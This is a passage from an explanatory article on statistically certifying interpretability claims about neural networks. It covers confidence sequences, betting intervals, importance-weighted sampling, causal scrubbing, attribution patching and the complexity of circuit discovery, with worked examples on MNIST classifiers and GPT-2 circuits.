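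A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that are all correct together with probability 1 − δ. The researcher can check after every swap and stop at any point. One way to build it is to divide the permitted error among all the sample sizes, giving the nth interval the share

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

These shares add up to δ. Replacing δ with δₙ in Hoeffding's formula gives the margin after n swaps. Being free to stop at any time raises the number of swaps needed for a margin of 0.05 from 738, for a fixed sample, to 4,172.

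Much of that cost comes from Hoeffding's formula, which gives the same margin whether every swap passes or half of them fail. A second kind of sequence, based on betting, takes advantage of consistent results. To test whether the failure rate could be m, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on each swap at odds that are fair if m is correct. Each result multiplies the gambler's money by

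1 + λ(B − m)

where B is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The gambler chooses λ, the size and direction of the bet, before seeing the result. If m really is the failure rate, the gambler gains nothing on average and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. A researcher can therefore rule out every m at which the gambler gets there. The rates that remain form the interval.

With m = 10% and λ = −0.5, a bet on passing, each pass multiplies the money by 1.05 and each failure multiplies it by 0.55. After 62 straight passes, the gambler has more than 20 units, and the researcher can conclude that the failure rate is below 10%. One failure would cancel the gains from about 12 passes.

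For reference, Asiaee compared a network with an identical copy of itself, so no test could fail. The table shows those results next to the results for the fixed samples.

| Claim, when nothing fails | Fixed sample | Betting sequence | Hoeffding sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 64 | 889 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 125 | 4,172 |

Betting intervals need about twice as many runs as a fixed sample, which seems reasonable given that they let you stop at any time. In 500 simulated tests, checked after every ten runs, the 95% betting intervals contained the true value 96.6% of the time.

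### Looking for failures on purpose

Once a few swaps have failed, it is natural to try more like them. A plain average would then understate IIA, since the sample contains too many difficult cases. Asiaee's remedy is to draw a share α of the interventions from a distribution aimed at likely failures and the rest from the declared one. Each result then gets the weight

w = (probability under the declared distribution) / (probability under the mixture)

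Suppose 1% of swaps are of a suspicious type and all of them fail, while the others pass. If a fraction α = 0.3 of the sample consists of extra draws from this type alone, about 31% of the sample fails. Each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.307 = 0.033, so the weighted failure rate is still 1%. No weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), or 1.43 here, which keeps a rare draw from dominating the average.

The proof covers the case where a researcher steers only the interventions and still draws the bases from the declared distribution. A researcher who also picked suspicious bases would have to weight those choices too.

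Using earlier failures to steer the sampling didn't reduce the number of runs needed in the experiments. Showing that one compressed network scored below 0.70 took a median of 88 runs with ordinary sampling and 118 with steering. Certifying another at 0.90 took medians of 1,217 and 3,800 runs, respectively. There were only five repetitions of each, and the failures may have been spread too evenly for steering to help. Steering should work better where failures are concentrated in a few recognisable inputs.

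### Certifying compressed networks and circuits

The main experiment used a small classifier trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Its second hidden layer has 512 units, and Asiaee made smaller versions of the network that keep or merge some of them. The smaller network serves as the high-level model. Each run takes two images and copies each remaining unit's activation from one to the other with probability p, then makes the corresponding swaps in the original network. Fidelity is the share of runs in which both networks then predict the same digit, so it is a form of IIA.

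| Compressed network | Fidelity at p = 0.1 | Fidelity at p = 0.5 | Runs to certify 0.90 at p = 0.1, betting | Same, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 most variable units | 0.990 | 0.689 | 64 | 1,141 |
| Units merged into 256 | 0.984 | 0.559 | 93 | 1,219 |
| 256 random units | 0.954 | 0.521 | 249 | 3,549 |
| Units merged into 128 | 0.956 | 0.483 | 131 | 3,393 |
| 128 most variable units | 0.917 | 0.493 | 4,725 | Over 10,000 |

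The first network agrees with the original 99% of the time when a swap moves about 26 of its 256 units (p = 0.1), and 69% of the time when it moves about 128 (p = 0.5). No number of runs at p = 0.1 would have revealed this drop in agreement, though some of the extra disagreement may come from divergent activations.

The number of runs a claim needs depends mostly on how far the true score is above the threshold. A network at 0.990 needed 64 runs to certify 0.90, while one at 0.917 needed 4,725. Luck matters too. The third and fourth networks have nearly the same fidelity, but one took almost twice as many runs by betting. The first took only 64, as few as the identical copy, presumably because none of its early runs failed, which would happen about half the time at a fidelity of 0.99.

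At p = 0.5, fidelity also depends on the similarity measure. In a separate analysis, counting exact matches gave 0.674, while a graded comparison of the networks' output probabilities gave 0.578, and the intervals did not overlap. Asiaee could not detect a difference between the measures at p = 0.2 and below.

To compare two explanations, a researcher can test both on the same swaps and compute a confidence interval for the difference in accuracy. For the merged and random networks with 256 units, the difference at p = 0.5 was about 3.3 points. The margin of error was 6.7 points with Hoeffding's method and 1.6 with the betting method, so only the betting interval excludes zero. Using the same swaps would also help when comparing an alignment with a control that does nothing, because uninformative swaps would largely cancel out.

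A second experiment tested circuits, sets of attention heads in GPT-2 small that earlier work had linked to the indirect object task. It copied a circuit's activations from a normal prompt into a corrupted one and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name returned. Circuits of 3 to 13 heads recovered 96–97% on average. The betting method needed 102 to 118 runs to certify a recovery of 90%, and 357 to 1,545 to certify 95%. Hoeffding's method needed at least 1,875 runs to certify 90% and did not certify 95% within the budget of 2,000.

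Neither experiment tested a human-level variable such as a running total. The mathematics still applies, because it needs only independent draws and a bounded score, but the run counts are at best a guide. A narrow interval also doesn't fix a bad test, because a flexible map that computes the variable by itself would be certified as quickly as a genuine alignment.

### What random draws miss

An average can be accurate even when a region of inputs is untested. If a region holds 0.1% of inputs, 1,000 random draws miss it 37% of the time, since 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.37. Each swap draws two inputs, so 1,000 swaps miss it about 14% of the time. Swaps that do reach the region usually add only a failure or two in 1,000, which looks like noise.

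Some failures occur only when the base and the source both come from the region. A random swap has a one-in-a-million chance of drawing such a pair, so a 95% chance of testing at least one requires about 3 million swaps. If the researcher can recognise the region in advance, they can sample both inputs from it, and 59 swaps without a failure are again enough for the 95% claim.

The number of possible swaps also grows quickly with the number of variables. With N inputs and m variables, there are N choices of base, and each variable can keep its value or take it from any of N sources. That gives

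N × (N + 1)ᵐ

combinations, including the ordinary runs. For the 1,000 sums, this is about a million with one variable, a billion with two and a trillion with three. Hoeffding's margin doesn't depend on this total, so 738 swaps still estimate the average to within 0.05, but they cover a vanishing share of the combinations. Suppose a model has ten variables and fails only when two particular ones are swapped together. If each is swapped with probability 0.1, the failure shows up in 1% of tests. Swapping one variable at a time would never produce it.

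*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes a stricter standard that uses the largest error over all the interventions instead of the average. With pass/fail scoring, one failed swap would give the worst possible score. Random sampling can refute a worst-case claim but can't establish it, because the sample may miss a swap that fails.

Formal verification can establish such a claim, but it takes longer than testing sampled inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) joins a network and a proposed circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A verification program then tries to prove that the two outputs stay within a set tolerance of each other for every image in a small neighbourhood of given images. On MNIST, finding a circuit with this guarantee took about ten minutes, while a search that checked only sampled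 images took a third of a second. Only 19% of the circuits from the faster search stayed within the tolerance throughout the neighbourhood.

Hadad and colleagues also proved a version closer to a swap test, in which the components outside the circuit may take any activations that images in the neighbourhood can produce. They did all of this on small vision networks, and they acknowledge that current verification tools can't handle state-of-the-art models.

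A proof or confidence interval applies only to the inputs it was declared for. An interval computed from prompts with 10 statements gives no assurance about prompts with 20, however many swaps were used.

### Letting the hypothesis choose the swaps

One way to handle the growing number of combinations is to replace many parts of the network in a single run. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes every replacement that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true, all in the same run.

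Take the hypothesis that the network adds X and Y first, and the input (2, 7, 4), with the answer 13. The method works backwards from the output:

1. Replace the activations for P with those from a random input that has the same total, such as (3, 6, 1).
2. Do the same for Z, using a random input in which Z is also 4.
3. Replace everything the hypothesis calls unimportant with activations from any random input.
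4. Repeat the procedure for whatever feeds into P, so that X = 3 and Y = 6 may come from two further inputs.

If the hypothesis is right, the network should still answer 13. The high-level model never predicts a changed output, but a wrong hypothesis can still fail the test. If the network kept its total somewhere else, step 3 would scramble the total and the answer would usually be wrong. In a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, one run combined up to 51 inputs. A hypothesis with three detailed claims preserved 72% of the transformer's performance, compared with 84–88% for less detailed versions.

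Causal scrubbing saves the researcher from testing each combination of variables separately, and it also tests whether the parts left out of the hypothesis matter. The average must still be taken over a sample large enough for the desired margin of error. The method also depends on finding inputs that agree on a variable, which can be impossible for a new input. In the sum (11, 12, 5), the first two numbers total 23, but that total never exceeds 20 in the 1,000 familiar sums, so scrubbing has no matching input to use. An interchange intervention can still copy the 23 into a run on (1, 2, 3) and check for an answer of 26.

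Redwood Research warns that the method can accept false hypotheses, for example when two features always occur together in the data. A hypothesis that every detail of every activation matters permits no replacements, so it passes automatically.

### Estimating swaps from gradients

Another saving is to estimate a swap's effect without running it. Attribution patching multiplies the difference between the source and base activations at a site by the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change there:

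estimated effect = (h(s) − h(b)) · (gradient of the output score at h(b))

For one pair of prompts, two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every component of the network. Running the swaps instead would take one pass per component, and the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found two ways the estimate can miss an important component. The first is when the network's response is flat. If a swap moves the input of a sigmoid unit from 10 to −10, the output drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0, but the slope at 10 is so small that the estimated drop is 0.0009. The second is when a component has a positive effect by one route and a negative effect by another. If the two nearly cancel, a small error in either can make the estimate far too low.

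The improved method, AtP*, recalculates the attention step exactly and repeats the backward pass, removing one layer's contribution each time. Researchers then run real swaps on the highest-ranked components to find false positives. They also swap random groups of the remaining components to calculate how large an undetected effect could still be.

These methods reduce the computation needed to find a site, and could in principle also help test a known site on many inputs. If the references' activations and gradients are stored, one forward and one backward pass on x would give estimates for every reference in both directions. But IIA depends on whether the final answer matches a prediction, and a swap can be too large a change for a gradient to estimate accurately. The estimates are better suited to choosing which swaps to run first, and Asiaee suggests using them to guide sampling.

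*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to find circuits without interventions. The computation it requires grows roughly with the square of the number of locations considered, so whether it takes less computation than an intervention-based search depends on that number. Testing the resulting circuit still requires swaps.

### What no fast method can promise

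Some searches are hard for any algorithm. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study a problem close to finding an alignment. Given a network, a source input and a set of bases, the problem is to decide whether there is a single group of at most k neurons such that giving those neurons their source activations, and leaving all others at their base activations, produces the source's answer in every base.

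They prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false. The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow, the group is small, or an approximate answer is enough, under any of the five definitions of approximation they consider.

The problem becomes easy if the group can be any size and only one of its neurons has to be essential. Copying no neurons leaves the base's answer in place, and copying all of them gives the source's answer. If the researcher adds neurons one at a time, at some step the group must start to work for every base, and the neuron added at that step is essential to that group. The group may contain many neurons that contribute nothing. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that practical search methods are good at finding such groups, which could explain why published circuits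 often include unnecessary parts.

A related problem is to find a small circuit that reproduces the network's output by itself. They also show that this problem is in a harder complexity class when the circuit must work on all possible inputs than when it must work on one known input. A fast search that succeeds on known inputs therefore can't be expected to find a circuit that works on every input.

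These are worst-case results about multi-layer perceptrons, a simple type of network that also forms part of every transformer. Trained networks might be easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. The proofs don't apply directly to DAS, which searches over rotations instead of groups of neurons, but DAS isn't guaranteed to find the best alignment either. Checking an alignment that someone has already found is much easier, since the computation a local test needs doesn't depend on how long the search took.
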